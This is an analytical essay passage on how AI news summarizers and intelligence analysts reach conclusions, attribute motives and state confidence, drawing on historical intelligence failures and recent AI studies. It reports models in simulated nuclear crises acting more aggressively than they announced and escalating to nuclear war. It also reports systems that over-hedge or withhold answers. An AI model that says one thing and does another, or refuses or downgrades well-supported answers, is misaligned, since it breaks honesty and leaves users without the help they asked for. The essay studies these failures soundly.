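A comparison on 200 of the study's cases bears most closely on Heuer's idea. The models received either library pages picked out by a keyword search or the same pages rearranged to show which findings two diagnoses shared and which distinguished them. The rearrangement alone raised accuracy by 4 to 6 percentage points in all five models, a modest gain but better than ACH achieved with people. But the models had an advantage because the library identified which findings were diagnostic, whereas analysts using ACH have to work that out themselves.

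### Agents that settle on a conclusion

A research agent is a program that uses a language model to plan its own searches and then write a report. This is closer to what a news summarizer does, since an early guess affects what the agent searches for next. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source agent on two sets of research tasks and measured what share of the conclusions it accepted along the way contradicted evidence it later collected. With GPT-4o, an old model, the share was 31.7%. When the agent first ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility, starting from the most plausible one lowered the share to 24.0%, and starting from the least plausible raised it to 46.4%.

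This measure probably understates the problem, because an agent that stops looking never finds the evidence that would have overturned its conclusion. If a summarizer decided at 14:30 that a drone had hit the depot and then searched only for who launched it, the measure might record no error.

In their remedy, before the agent accepts a conclusion, a second model call predicts how hard it would be to undo. The system blocks risky conclusions and, if later evidence contradicts an accepted one, withdraws whatever the agent had built on it. This reduced the number of overturned conclusions by 59% and took 14% longer. The share of the benchmark's target findings that appeared in the finished reports rose by only 3.6 percentage points, and with GPT-4o the reports still missed about four-fifths of them. The researchers didn't check whether the predictions were accurate.

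Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs in a model's internal activity that it had settled too soon. They ran an agent ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the model's internal states across runs. When the states were alike by the fourth step, the runs tended to continue in similar ways. But the states were about as alike on questions the agent kept getting wrong as on those it got right, so similar states show that a model has settled, but not whether it settled too soon. Much of the similarity also came from the runs having retrieved the same documents. Getting "drone strike" each time you ask a chatbot the same question is therefore little reassurance that the answer is right.

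### How far this carries over to news

None of these are news tasks. The medical study's ten diagnoses always included the right one, whereas the true cause of an explosion may be something nobody has suggested yet. Its observations came from doctors who examined the patient, apart from misleading ones that the researchers planted in some experiments. Three models from different companies also had to agree on when the evidence became sufficient, and fewer than 60% of the candidate cases made it into the final set, so the benchmark favours cases with a clear turning point, which some events never have. The percentages therefore don't measure how often premature closure occurs in news summaries.

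The tendency seems likely to carry over to news, since it appeared in models from several developers and in both medical and research tasks. The dependence on order may well be worse with news, where early reports are often the least reliable. Waiting is less practical, though. A doctor can order another test before naming a disease, but someone who asks at 15:00 what happened at the port wants an answer then, and a system that gave no answer, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did, would be no use to her. The system can instead give what is known, list the causes that are still possible, and say what evidence would decide between them.

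A builder could borrow the part of the medical procedure that doesn't need a library. One model call would list the possible causes from the bare fact of an explosion, before it sees anyone's theory. A second would note which causes each group of reports with a common origin helps tell apart. A third would check the draft account and reject any cause stated as fact while a rival was still close. Without the library, Feng and colleagues' version still raised accuracy by 2 to 43 percentage points for four of the five models in the 200-case comparison, measured against their unaided scores on the full set. Qwen3-32B's accuracy stayed about the same. The three steps need little enough computing to try on old news stories, where the builder can also check whether the extra caution makes the system withhold causes that investigators had already confirmed.

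## Describing what the people involved intend

Even a writer who has counted the sources and left open which cause is right usually has to say something about motives. At 15:55 on the day of the depot explosion, the neighbouring government closed its airspace for twelve hours. It may have feared retaliation, wanted to hide something or simply decided to keep aircraft away from a fire. The writer can't observe the government's reason directly and has to infer it from what the government did and said. Where that evidence runs out, the writer may be tempted to ask what they would have done themselves.

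### Cuba, September 1962

In 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its shipments of arms to Cuba. In a Special National Intelligence Estimate of 19 September, SNIE 85-3-62, American analysts judged that the Soviets mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They saw that medium-range missiles in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, but they thought Moscow was unlikely to send any. Doing so would have broken with past Soviet practice, and they believed Soviet leaders knew that an offensive base might provoke the United States to intervene. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

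In *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), Sherman Kent defended the estimate, which the CIA board he headed had produced. He pointed out that the analysts had almost no direct evidence of missiles. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand reports from the previous six months and found eight that might have referred to strategic weapons. Kent thought two or three of those should have raised an alarm, and none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that observers on the ground were wrong.

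The analysts therefore reasoned from precedent. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and the analysts assumed that those leaders understood how angry Americans were about a communist Cuba. Kent explained the error by saying that "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." He took some comfort from the outcome, because the United States reacted about as strongly as his analysts had expected and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, backed down. In Kent's view, Khrushchev had misjudged American resolve, which the analysts had judged correctly.

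Michael Douglas Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, replied that Kent's analysts had never examined their picture of a Soviet leader. They had imagined "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion. Kent's article gives no sign that anybody questioned whether Moscow knew how Americans felt. Smith thinks an explicit check of assumptions would have raised the question, though it might not have changed the conclusion.

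The analysts were right about what Khrushchev wanted. According to Smith, he feared an American invasion of Cuba and expected that the United States wouldn't dare to act once the missiles were operational. So the aim the analysts attributed to him was a reason to send missiles, if he believed they would deter an attack and not provoke one. Kent admits that his staff didn't draw this conclusion. Kent's later guess, that the Soviets thought American resolve had softened, also seems to have been wrong, because Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive.

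Kent's defence is still partly convincing. Like Betts after him, he thought readers tire of constant worst-case predictions, which can also frighten them into a bad decision. John McCone, the CIA's director, did expect missiles and told officials so on 10 August. He was right, but that doesn't show his method would have worked in other crises, and Smith cites a study that found no general lesson in it.

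### Whose beliefs the analyst uses

Analysts often confuse mirror imaging, in which they assume that another actor reasons as they would, with a different assumption, that the actor is rational. A rational actor $A$ chooses the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{s} P_A(s \mid a)\, U_A(s)$$

$P_A(s \mid a)$ is how likely the actor thinks action $a$ is to lead to outcome $s$, and $U_A(s)$ is how much the actor values that outcome. The actor picks the action that looks best given its own beliefs and aims. An analyst who mirror-images puts her own beliefs or values in place of the actor's, or assumes that the actor makes decisions by the same rules as her own government. She can do this even while assuming that the actor is perfectly rational.

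Suppose, with invented numbers, that missiles in Cuba are worth 10 to Khrushchev if the Americans accept them, and that he loses 50 if they force him to withdraw. Sending them makes sense if he thinks the chance of being forced to withdraw is below one in six. An analyst who puts that chance at 60% will calculate an expected loss of 26 and conclude that he won't send them. If Khrushchev puts it at 10%, he expects a gain of 4. Both calculations are rational, but the analyst's prediction fails because she used her own estimate of the American reaction instead of his.

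Assuming that a leader will act rationally is often sound. Kent says that analysts had correctly predicted foreign governments' behavior in hundreds of estimates, but that this works only if the leader is in his right mind, discusses the decision with advisers, knows his country's traditional interests and is well informed. The last condition is easy to overlook. Kent wondered afterwards whether the Soviet ambassador in Washington had reported the American mood accurately but Moscow had preferred what its spies had stolen. If so, analysts could have predicted better by studying what information reached Khrushchev.

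Smith treats Kent's remark about Khrushchev as an example of the "rational actor" fallacy, a close relative of mirror imaging. The formula suggests that mirror imaging was the larger fault, because the decision looks reasonable when Khrushchev's own beliefs are used. The distinction matters because an analyst who decides that the other side is irrational stops trying to explain its decisions, when she could be checking whether she has its beliefs wrong.

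### The Soviet war scare of 1983

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. In May and August 1984, American intelligence agencies told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war, and that their talk of war was propaganda.

Six years later, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had access to the secret files, disagreed. In *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the board concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared a first strike and that the agencies had understated the risk. It blamed the analysts for explaining away facts that didn't fit, and warned that analysts who seek a single strong conclusion are likely to fall back on mirror imaging, the belief that "our adversaries think the way we do". Because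 Americans knew they weren't going to start a nuclear war, they could easily assume that the Soviets knew it too.

The board wanted analysts to write out three explanations in full. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda to slow the American arms build-up, exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle and a poor economy at home, or expressing real fear. Analysts would then estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that real fear has a probability of 15% and wrongly rejecting it would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from rejecting it is 150. If propaganda has a probability of 85% and wrongly rejecting it would do 5 units of harm, the expected harm from rejecting it is about 4. An analyst could reasonably tell the president that the scare was probably propaganda and that the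 armed forces should still avoid anything that looked like preparation for an attack.

Historians still disagree about how serious the scare was. In *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) regard the board's report as the strongest evidence that the scare was real. They cite its account of more than 36 Soviet intelligence flights during the exercise, helicopters moving nuclear weapons to their delivery units, and a halt to other military flights from 4 to 10 November.

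The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from the Soviet side and found little sign of alarm among Soviet leaders. The first Politburo meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic matters. An East German report written beforehand explained that NATO was rehearsing nuclear war because the exercise called for it, not because of the international situation. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, when a disguised attack would have been most likely. RYaN, the Soviet effort to detect signs of a surprise attack, was still a research project, and its list of indicators wasn't final until 1986.

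Miles adds that many accounts of the scare rest, directly or indirectly, on one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain. This is source circularity, which Miles calls circular citation. Part of the board's report doesn't depend on Gordievsky, because American and British services detected some of the military movements themselves. But Miles has better evidence than those movements of why Soviet forces acted as they did. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader the next year, told the head of East Germany's secret police that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war."

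Miles's evidence has gaps too, because many of his witnesses were former Soviet officials who spoke years afterwards, and hindsight may have distorted their memories. Soviet leaders were probably worried about American military superiority in general, but the case that they expected an attack during Able Archer is weak. If that's right, the 1984 estimates were close to the truth but worded with more certainty than the evidence justified. The board acknowledged that some of its confidence came from information that nobody had in 1984.

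### Ukraine, February 2022

American intelligence agencies warned of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine before it began on 24 February 2022. Others were more doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, told Le Monde afterwards that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. This resembles the Cuban error, since President Putin did not necessarily see the cost as the French did.

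The Americans then made a different mistake. Many officials and analysts expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within days, but Ukraine held the city. In March 2022 Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told senators that he had wrongly doubted the Ukrainians' will to fight. This was not mirror imaging, because nobody expected Ukrainians to give up on the grounds that Americans would have done so in their place. Analysts can count tanks from satellite pictures, but they have no comparable way to measure how hard people will fight.

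### What mirror imaging could mean for a language model

A language model has no country or government of its own, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for one to assume that others reason as it does. It could mean at least three things, and each needs a different remedy.

A model might assume that others make decisions the way it does. Language models differ in the choices they make when put in charge of something, and one that would avoid escalating might expect everyone else to avoid it. A model might instead treat every government as a standard rational actor with the same sensible interests, whatever its history. Or it might adopt the viewpoint of its source texts, so that a model given ten American articles about a crisis describes the other side as American journalists do.

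Any of the three processes can lead a model to write that the neighbouring government "would not risk an attack a week before talks". A tester can find out which one did by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What the tester changes | What the tester would see if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model projects its own decision rule | The model. Several models get the same reports, and each says what it would do in the actor's place and what it expects the actor to do | The models' predictions differ, and each leans toward that model's own choice |
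| The model assumes a standard rational actor | The actor. The situation stays the same, but the actor's history, beliefs and habits change | The predictions hardly change, and they stay near the option that looks best to an outsider |
| The model borrows its sources' viewpoint | The documents. The model and the question stay the same, but the reports come from one side and then from the other | The predictions follow the documents |

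The causes can overlap. A model learns its decision rule from its training texts, so the model's apparent preference may come from the viewpoint that prevails on the English-language internet. Removing the documents from the model's input doesn't remove the influence of the training texts.

### Models as rival leaders

Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that models project their own reasoning onto their opponents. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises, against each other and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Payne scored the actions on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war (1,000), but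 the models saw only descriptions of them.

When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at the middle levels of the scale it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 called this "poor self-calibration" and concluded that Claude either couldn't predict how others would see its moves or couldn't control its own escalation. Payne calls this pure projection, because GPT-5.2 favored consistency and couldn't account for an opponent breaking its word on purpose.

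That explanation is plausible, but the rules of the game may also explain it. The program had a small probability of replacing a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, so GPT-5.2 had some reason to suspect that an opponent who went further than announced had lost control. GPT-5.2 also read Claude correctly at times, writing on another turn that Claude would "jump rungs" when it suited. Payne describes projection as occasional and illustrates it with quotations, so the study doesn't show how often it happens.

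The forecasting errors also suggest projection. On average, GPT-5.2 underestimated its opponents' aggression by 43 points, Gemini overestimated it by 55 and Claude was off by 6. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained player and Gemini the most erratic, so both models' errors are in the direction we would expect from projection. But the errors would be similar if all three models predicted the same average opponent, because GPT-5.2 mostly faced players more aggressive than itself, while Gemini often faced GPT-5.2. A tester could separate the two explanations by showing all three models one record of play and asking each to predict the same player's next move. This would be fairly easy because Payne has published his code and results.

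The worst forecasts in the study had a different cause. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained until it was about to lose, then escalated sharply. On the last turn of one game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it carried out and predicted a large conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose an extensive nuclear campaign, which the accident rule then raised to all-out nuclear war. Gemini had relied on GPT-5.2's record, as Kent's analysts relied on the Soviet record of caution, rather than assuming that GPT-5.2 was like itself. It missed that GPT-5.2's situation had changed. Advice to "look at how this actor has behaved before" is a good remedy for mirror imaging but does not prevent this error.

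### The standard actor

In 2024 Ryan Liu and colleagues at Princeton compared the predictions of five language models with a large set of choices that people had made between gambles. The models overestimated how often people would choose the option with the higher average payoff. When the models inferred what somebody wanted from that person's choices, their inferences resembled those people make, because people also tend to assume that others are rational. So a model that treats every leader as rational may have learned to do so from people. The models in that study are old now, and choosing between gambles with known odds is very different from making decisions in a border crisis.

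A 2024 wargame experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, comes closer. They gave language models and national security experts a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, and they did not make opponents with different characteristics behave in meaningfully different ways. If the models assumed a standard actor, a tester would see this lack of variation.

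*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the same error. It tested models on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, including whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the Ukrainian president, would wear a suit before June. Three models put the probability at 91–95%, reasoning that a pope's funeral requires formal dress. But Zelenskyy had dressed in military style since the first day of the invasion as a deliberate political statement. The models had predicted what a typical head of state would do. This is only one question, chosen because it makes the point well, so it doesn't show that the error is common.

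### When the news takes sides

Khandoga and colleagues' main experiment tested whether models borrow a viewpoint from their sources. They collected 111 betting markets about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 asked about territory, for example whether one side would control a certain town by a certain date, and 46 asked about diplomacy. Four models made about 93,000 predictions of how each market's price would move over periods from six hours to a week. The researchers kept each model the same and varied what it read:

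- only a description of the market and its current price;
- the same plus English-language material, including news articles, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments;
- all of that plus Ukrainian military sources, such as officers' and analysts' posts on the messaging service Telegram and the armed forces' daily reports.

The study also tried the chart and the news articles separately. The English collection had 16,457 articles, 63% of them from American outlets. It included no analysis in Ukrainian.

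| What three models read | How far their one-week forecasts on territory exceeded the market price, on average |
|---|---|
| Market description and price only | 2.0 percentage points |
| Plus English-language material | 3.4 percentage points |
| Plus Ukrainian military sources | 3.2 percentage points |

A positive number means the models forecast more Russian gains than the market did. The training data of the three models in the table ended before the markets closed. English material raised the forecasts of all three, by 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Flash's rise could be due to chance. When English material moved a model's forecast toward a Russian gain, the move was wrong 64–72% of the time. The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, served as a control because its training data covered the period and included many of the outcomes. Its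 moves toward a Russian gain were wrong about as often, at 72%. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from the articles.

The results don't support so strong a conclusion, because only 3 of the 65 territorial markets ended in a yes. In the other 62, the price of a "yes" eventually had to fall to zero. Anything that pushed forecasts upward, even at random, would therefore have been wrong more than half the time, for the control model as well as the others. The researchers compared the 64–72% with 50%, but the right baseline is higher, and they didn't estimate it. Their finding that the models did well when they predicted a fall has the same weakness.

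Because there were so few yes outcomes, the researchers measured bias against the market price instead of against what happened. The market overestimated Russian gains by 3.5 points, so they think the models' true bias is larger than the one they measured. The models' average error in one direction accounted for only 2–9% of their total squared error.

Comparing the same model on the same markets with and without the articles is more convincing, because falling prices affect both sets of forecasts. The English material did move forecasts toward Russian success. Khandoga and colleagues also looked at 444 of the models' written explanations. The phrase "advance into" appeared 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine, and the models discussed the possible consequences of Russian success 60 times but never those of Ukrainian success. Some of this difference probably reflects the questions,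 which were largely about places Russia was trying to take. The explanations still show how a model can describe only one army as having plans.

Adding Ukrainian sources reduced the bias in all three models, but only by between 0.1 and 0.3 points. It cancelled most of the effect of the English articles on Flash but hardly any on Pro. The forecasts also became more accurate on average, but this could be due to chance. On diplomatic questions, the Ukrainian military sources made Flash and Pro worse by almost 6%, presumably because frontline bloggers know little about negotiations. The researchers deliberately added only Ukrainian voices, so the experiment doesn't show what a balanced collection would do. It also covers only one war and somewhat old models.

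### Writing about motives

The simplest precaution is to separate what an actor did from why it did it. "The neighbouring government has closed its airspace for twelve hours" is a report, while "The neighbouring government is bracing for retaliation" is an inference, which implies that the government expects to be blamed for an attack. A builder can have the model first list acts and statements with their sources, then write any motives in a separate step that must name the acts supporting them. If no act favors one motive over another, the account can leave motives out, but readers will want to know the reason, so it helps to say that the government hasn't given one.

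A summary should take each actor's aims from its own sources where possible. At the depot, this means reading the neighbouring government's full statement in its own language rather than the defence ministry's summary. Search systems often won't retrieve the original unprompted, since they tend to return English pages even for questions in Hindi. Governments lie, so an actor's statements don't prove its motives. The American analysts of 1984 had good reason to suspect propaganda, but if the advisory board was right, they were wrong to treat that suspicion as conclusive. The most useful statements are those an actor makes to its allies or its own officials when it has little reason to impress the enemy, like Andropov's remark to the East Germans. These rarely become public during a crisis, so a summary written on the day should attribute stated aims ("the government says it closed its airspace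 for safety") without endorsing them.

Adding sources from each side helps correct a viewpoint taken from one side's sources, but Khandoga and colleagues' results suggest the correction will be partial. It also depends on choosing people who know about the question. These might be port workers and engineers on both sides of the border for the cause of the explosion, and diplomats and political reporters for the talks. A builder can easily check the effect by running the same question with each side's sources alone. If the two accounts describe different motives, the final version should give both and attribute them.

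Even with the right documents, a model may reason from the wrong premises if it projects its own rule onto the actor or imagines a standard one. To avoid this, it can ask what the actor would have to believe for each explanation to make sense. In September 1962, sending missiles made sense if Khrushchev thought the Americans would tolerate them once they were in place. That replaces a vague question about his character with a narrower one about whether any evidence showed what he expected the Americans to do. The analysts had no such evidence, which was a reason to be less sure of their answer. Asking what the actor would have to believe would also have helped in Payne's games with a deadline, where a player about to lose had good reason to abandon its old habits.

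Asking a model to play the other leader is a more popular technique, but Kent gives a reason to distrust it. One intelligence service set up a mock Kremlin staffed partly by former communists, who soon produced flawless Marxist answers that, in his opinion, no real Soviet leader would have taken seriously. A model told to speak as the neighbouring country's president may likewise give a fluent imitation of how such presidents sound in the news. Asking what the president would have to believe leaves less room for imitation.

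The neighbouring government might have closed its airspace for different reasons, each requiring different beliefs. If it had launched a drone, it would have to think that nobody could trace it, or that the attack was worth losing the talks. If it feared retaliation, it would have to think that the other side was going to blame it, which is easy to believe after the ministry's statement at 15:20. If it was worried about smoke and debris, it would only have to know about the fire, but then it would have little reason to close all its airspace. The denial and the closure fit the first two explanations about equally well, so at 17:00 the account could say: "The neighbouring government denies involvement and has closed its airspace for twelve hours. It has not said why."

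## Stating confidence and correcting the account

Even when writers leave a motive blank, they have to tell readers how sure to be of the rest of the account, and correct it when better evidence arrives. American officials had trouble with both after 11 September 2012, when armed men attacked a US diplomatic compound and a nearby CIA base in Benghazi, Libya, killing four Americans, including Ambassador Christopher Stevens. CIA analysts soon concluded that the attack had grown out of a protest outside the compound. There had been no protest, and the CIA did not withdraw the claim until 24 September.

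### The protest in Benghazi

A protest in Benghazi seemed plausible. Hours earlier, a crowd had stormed the American embassy in Cairo over an American-made video that mocked Islam, and protests broke out in about forty other cities over the following days. *Investigative Report on the Terrorist Attacks on U.S. Facilities in Benghazi, Libya* (2014), by Rogers and Ruppersberger, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House intelligence committee, lists 21 reports of a Benghazi protest among the material analysts received. Fourteen came from the Open Source Center, which monitors foreign media, four from the NSA, two from the Defense Department and one from the CIA.

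The number of reports overstates the evidence, because some intelligence reports had copied press stories. When the CIA reviewed its own work, it cited eleven reports, of which six were press articles and two were public statements by Ansar al-Sharia, a militia whose members had taken part in the attack. The militia called the attack a "spontaneous and popular uprising", but a group suspected of murder has an obvious reason to describe it that way.

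The CIA's first update, on 12 September, had been right. It described "an intentional assault and not the escalation of a peaceful protest", because the attackers had carried weapons from the start. But the update named no source for this, so analysts left the judgment out of everything they wrote afterwards.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 September | The CIA's first update describes an intentional assault |
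| 13 September | A CIA article describes the attack as beginning "spontaneously" |
| 14 September | The CIA's office in Tripoli sends the first report suggesting that there was no protest |
| 15 September | The head of that office repeats the point in an email to headquarters; the FBI begins interviewing survivors in Germany |
| 16 September | Susan Rice, the US ambassador to the United Nations, describes a protest on five television programmes |
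| 18 September | The FBI and CIA watch security-camera footage that shows no protest |
| 20 or 22 September (official accounts differ) | The FBI circulates its first interviews with survivors |
| 24 September | The CIA changes its assessment |

The CIA's review found that analysts hadn't closely questioned whether there was a protest, because the idea seemed plausible. This was premature closure, and the agency's rules about evidence made the mistake harder to correct. The CIA doesn't normally base its analysis on emails from the field, since informal accounts often change by the time officers write them up. Michael Morell, the deputy director, noticed the email from Tripoli and asked for the evidence behind it. On 16 September analysts called the Tripoli view the "most definitive account to date", but they still wrote that reports conflicted.

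The rule normally makes sense, and the head of the Tripoli office had not been in Benghazi. But he had talked to people who had, so the rule gave a newspaper interview with a stranger more weight than the accounts of the Americans who had defended the compound.

### A caveat that covered everything

On 14 September the House committee asked the CIA for talking points, a short text that members could use in public without revealing secrets. The CIA's text went through twelve versions in about 24 hours, and anyone can follow the changes in the drafting emails, which the White House released in May 2013.

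The first version stated that the attacks "were spontaneously inspired by the protests at the US Embassy in Cairo". About an hour later, the CIA's lawyers added the caveat "This assessment may change as additional information is collected and analyzed". That afternoon the agency's press office changed "attacks" to "demonstrations" because CIA staff worried that the draft implied they knew who had killed the Americans, which could have harmed the FBI's investigation. But the edit also changed the claim about Benghazi, which now read "The currently available information suggests that the demonstrations in Benghazi were spontaneously inspired" by those in Cairo. The word "suggests" expresses uncertainty about what inspired the demonstrations, but not about whether they happened.

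The caveat stayed in the final talking points, and Rice used a similar one on television. Jacobson (2013) collected the transcripts for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *Jay Carney says Susan Rice didn't play down terrorist involvement in Benghazi*. On four of the five programmes, Rice called the protest account the best assessment or information available, and in the same sentence told viewers that it was "in fact" what had happened. She also blamed the video, which the talking points didn't mention. On ABC she ended by saying that the investigation would settle the matter and that this was the best information so far. The interviewer then asked why security had broken down, without asking which part of the story might change (ABC News, *'This Week' Transcript*).

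Republicans accused the administration of using a story about a protest to hide a terrorist attack, weeks before a presidential election. The White House replied that officials had given the facts as they knew them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Benghazi emails* quotes David Petraeus, the CIA's director, on the final text: "Frankly, I'd just as soon not use this". Rogers and Ruppersberger called the drafting process flawed but found that analysts did have intelligence pointing to a protest. On 27 November, eleven weeks after the attack, Rice told reporters that there had been no protest.

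Whatever anyone's motives were, the caveat was badly designed. Any assessment may change, so the warning didn't help listeners tell the solid parts of the account (armed men attacked, four Americans died) from the doubtful claim that there had been a protest. It could have read "press reports describe a protest, but we have not yet heard from the Americans who were there". If Rice had repeated that sentence, viewers would have learned which claim was doubtful and why.

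### Two kinds of uncertainty

The talking points also blurred likelihood and confidence, which analysts try to keep apart. Likelihood is how probable a statement is, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that judgment is. We can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. At the depot in the port city, an accident is anywhere from 62% to 91% likely, depending on how often welders work beside the tanks. An analyst may sensibly write that an accident is more likely than a drone strike, but her confidence should be low, because one phone call could move the figure by almost 30 points.

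Sherman Kent, whose office later produced the mistaken estimate on Cuba, discovered in 1951 how loosely people use words for likelihood. As he recounts in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, an estimate had called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what odds he had meant. Kent said 65–35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the official, who had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him, and their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

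Kent proposed a fixed list of words with a range of probabilities for each, but the agencies were slow to adopt it. A history on the CIA's website quotes an official who complained that the agencies had discussed it for more than ten years with results "not thus far impressive". Confidence got even less attention. According to the National Intelligence University, the faulty October 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons stated confidence levels without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring the agencies to check how well their reports expressed uncertainty.

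The current American rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. The directive, also known as ICD 203, requires analysts to express likelihood using words from one of two sets.

| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
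| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The directive also forbids putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Some readers of "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely" will blend the two and conclude that an attack is only moderately likely. Analysts should also explain where the uncertainty comes from and what new evidence would change it, which the Benghazi talking points did not do.

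A list of definitions helps only readers who look at it. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues asked 924 people online to put numbers on statements that used the directive's words. Without a guide, their interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. Neither a link to the full table nor a note that appeared when readers pointed at the word improved this substantially. Printing the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised the match to 66%. A summary that uses these words should therefore print the ranges beside them. It should also use few such words, because about a third of interpretations still didn't match the official ranges.

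No similar table exists for confidence, and a summary for the public probably doesn't need one. "This rests on one resident who heard a noise" is more useful to readers than "low confidence", because they can decide how much to trust the resident and will know what to look for in later reports.

### What happens when models are told to be careful

ChatGPT flatly denied that American forces had captured Maduro, and a denial like that might lead a developer to make a model hedge more. In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) show how more hedging can go wrong. They collected 16 small packages of research papers and 96 conclusions that someone might draw from them. They checked every conclusion by hand and labelled 61 as having moderate support and 35 weak support. They then built a system that read each package, noted gaps in the evidence and used fixed rules to decide how strongly the papers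 supported each conclusion. It could also answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence".

The system downgraded 59 of the 61 moderately supported conclusions. Its labels matched the human ones in only 3 of 96 cases, whereas a program that always answered "moderate" would have matched 61. Kimi-K2.6, which the researchers asked for a label without giving it the rules, matched 66. That is barely better than always answering "moderate", so it was not a good judge of evidence either.

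One rule labelled a conclusion "uncertain" whenever a known gap related to its subject. If several papers show that a method works on a standard test, but nobody has tried it outside the laboratory, the conclusion that it works on the test is still well supported. The human labellers treated such conclusions that way, but the rule lowered their grade. In the depot example, the same rule would mark the fire chief's count of the dead as uncertain because nobody knows what caused the fire.

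To find out what else had gone wrong, Fu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash on the same conclusions, using a score from 0 to 1 that weights the two human labels equally. The three models averaged 0.530 when they could choose only "moderate" or "weak", and 0.223 when "uncertain" and "insufficient evidence" were added. Showing them the list of gaps as well barely changed the average (0.219). The full system with its rules scored 0.041, so the researchers attribute about 63% of the total fall to the extra labels.

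Much of that 63% may come from the scoring, because the human labels had only two values and "uncertain" always counted as a mistake, even for a thinly supported conclusion. When the researchers counted both cautious labels as "weak", Claude Sonnet's best score rose from 0.270 to 0.647, above the 0.555 it got when choosing between two labels. GPT-4o and Gemini Flash still finished slightly below their two-label scores. These are old models, and 96 conclusions is a small test. But a builder who lets a summarizer label claims "uncertain" should check how often it uses that label for well-supported claims. Labeling everything uncertain helps readers no more than saying "this assessment may change".

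### Do models revise too little or too much?

Three lines of research on how models revise their conclusions seem to contradict one another. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) found that models keep conclusions after evidence has overturned them. In one example of the reasoning it tests, we hear that Tweety is a bird, conclude that Tweety flies, and then learn that Tweety is a penguin. The test replaces the birds with invented words so that a model can't answer from memory. Nine models went through 900 conversations in which facts arrived one at a time. After each fact, the models answered whether the conclusion still held (yes, no or unknown), and in some conversations also whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it.

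Nearly all the models did better when a new fact supported their existing conclusion than when it undermined that conclusion. Several correctly answered that a fact weakened the conclusion and then repeated the conclusion unchanged. In the depot example, a chatbot doing this would describe the fire chief's statement as evidence against a drone, under the headline "Drone strike on fuel depot". The tasks were hard for the models overall. GPT-5.1, without extended reasoning, got 64% of the yes-no-unknown questions right on the easier set of one type of problem and 55% on the harder set.

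Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their measure can't distinguish it from a simple tendency to repeat the current answer. The right response is to repeat the answer when a new fact supports it and change the answer when a new fact defeats it, so a model that always repeated itself without reading the new fact would show the largest possible bias.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on laboratory problems in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. Five leading models, including GPT-5.4, chose batches of experiments in seven searches, such as a search for a better protein or catalyst. The researchers already had the results, so they could return them to the models immediately. Another model read each model's written reasoning and estimated what that model believed about the options. These estimates agreed fairly well with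 the experiments the model then chose.

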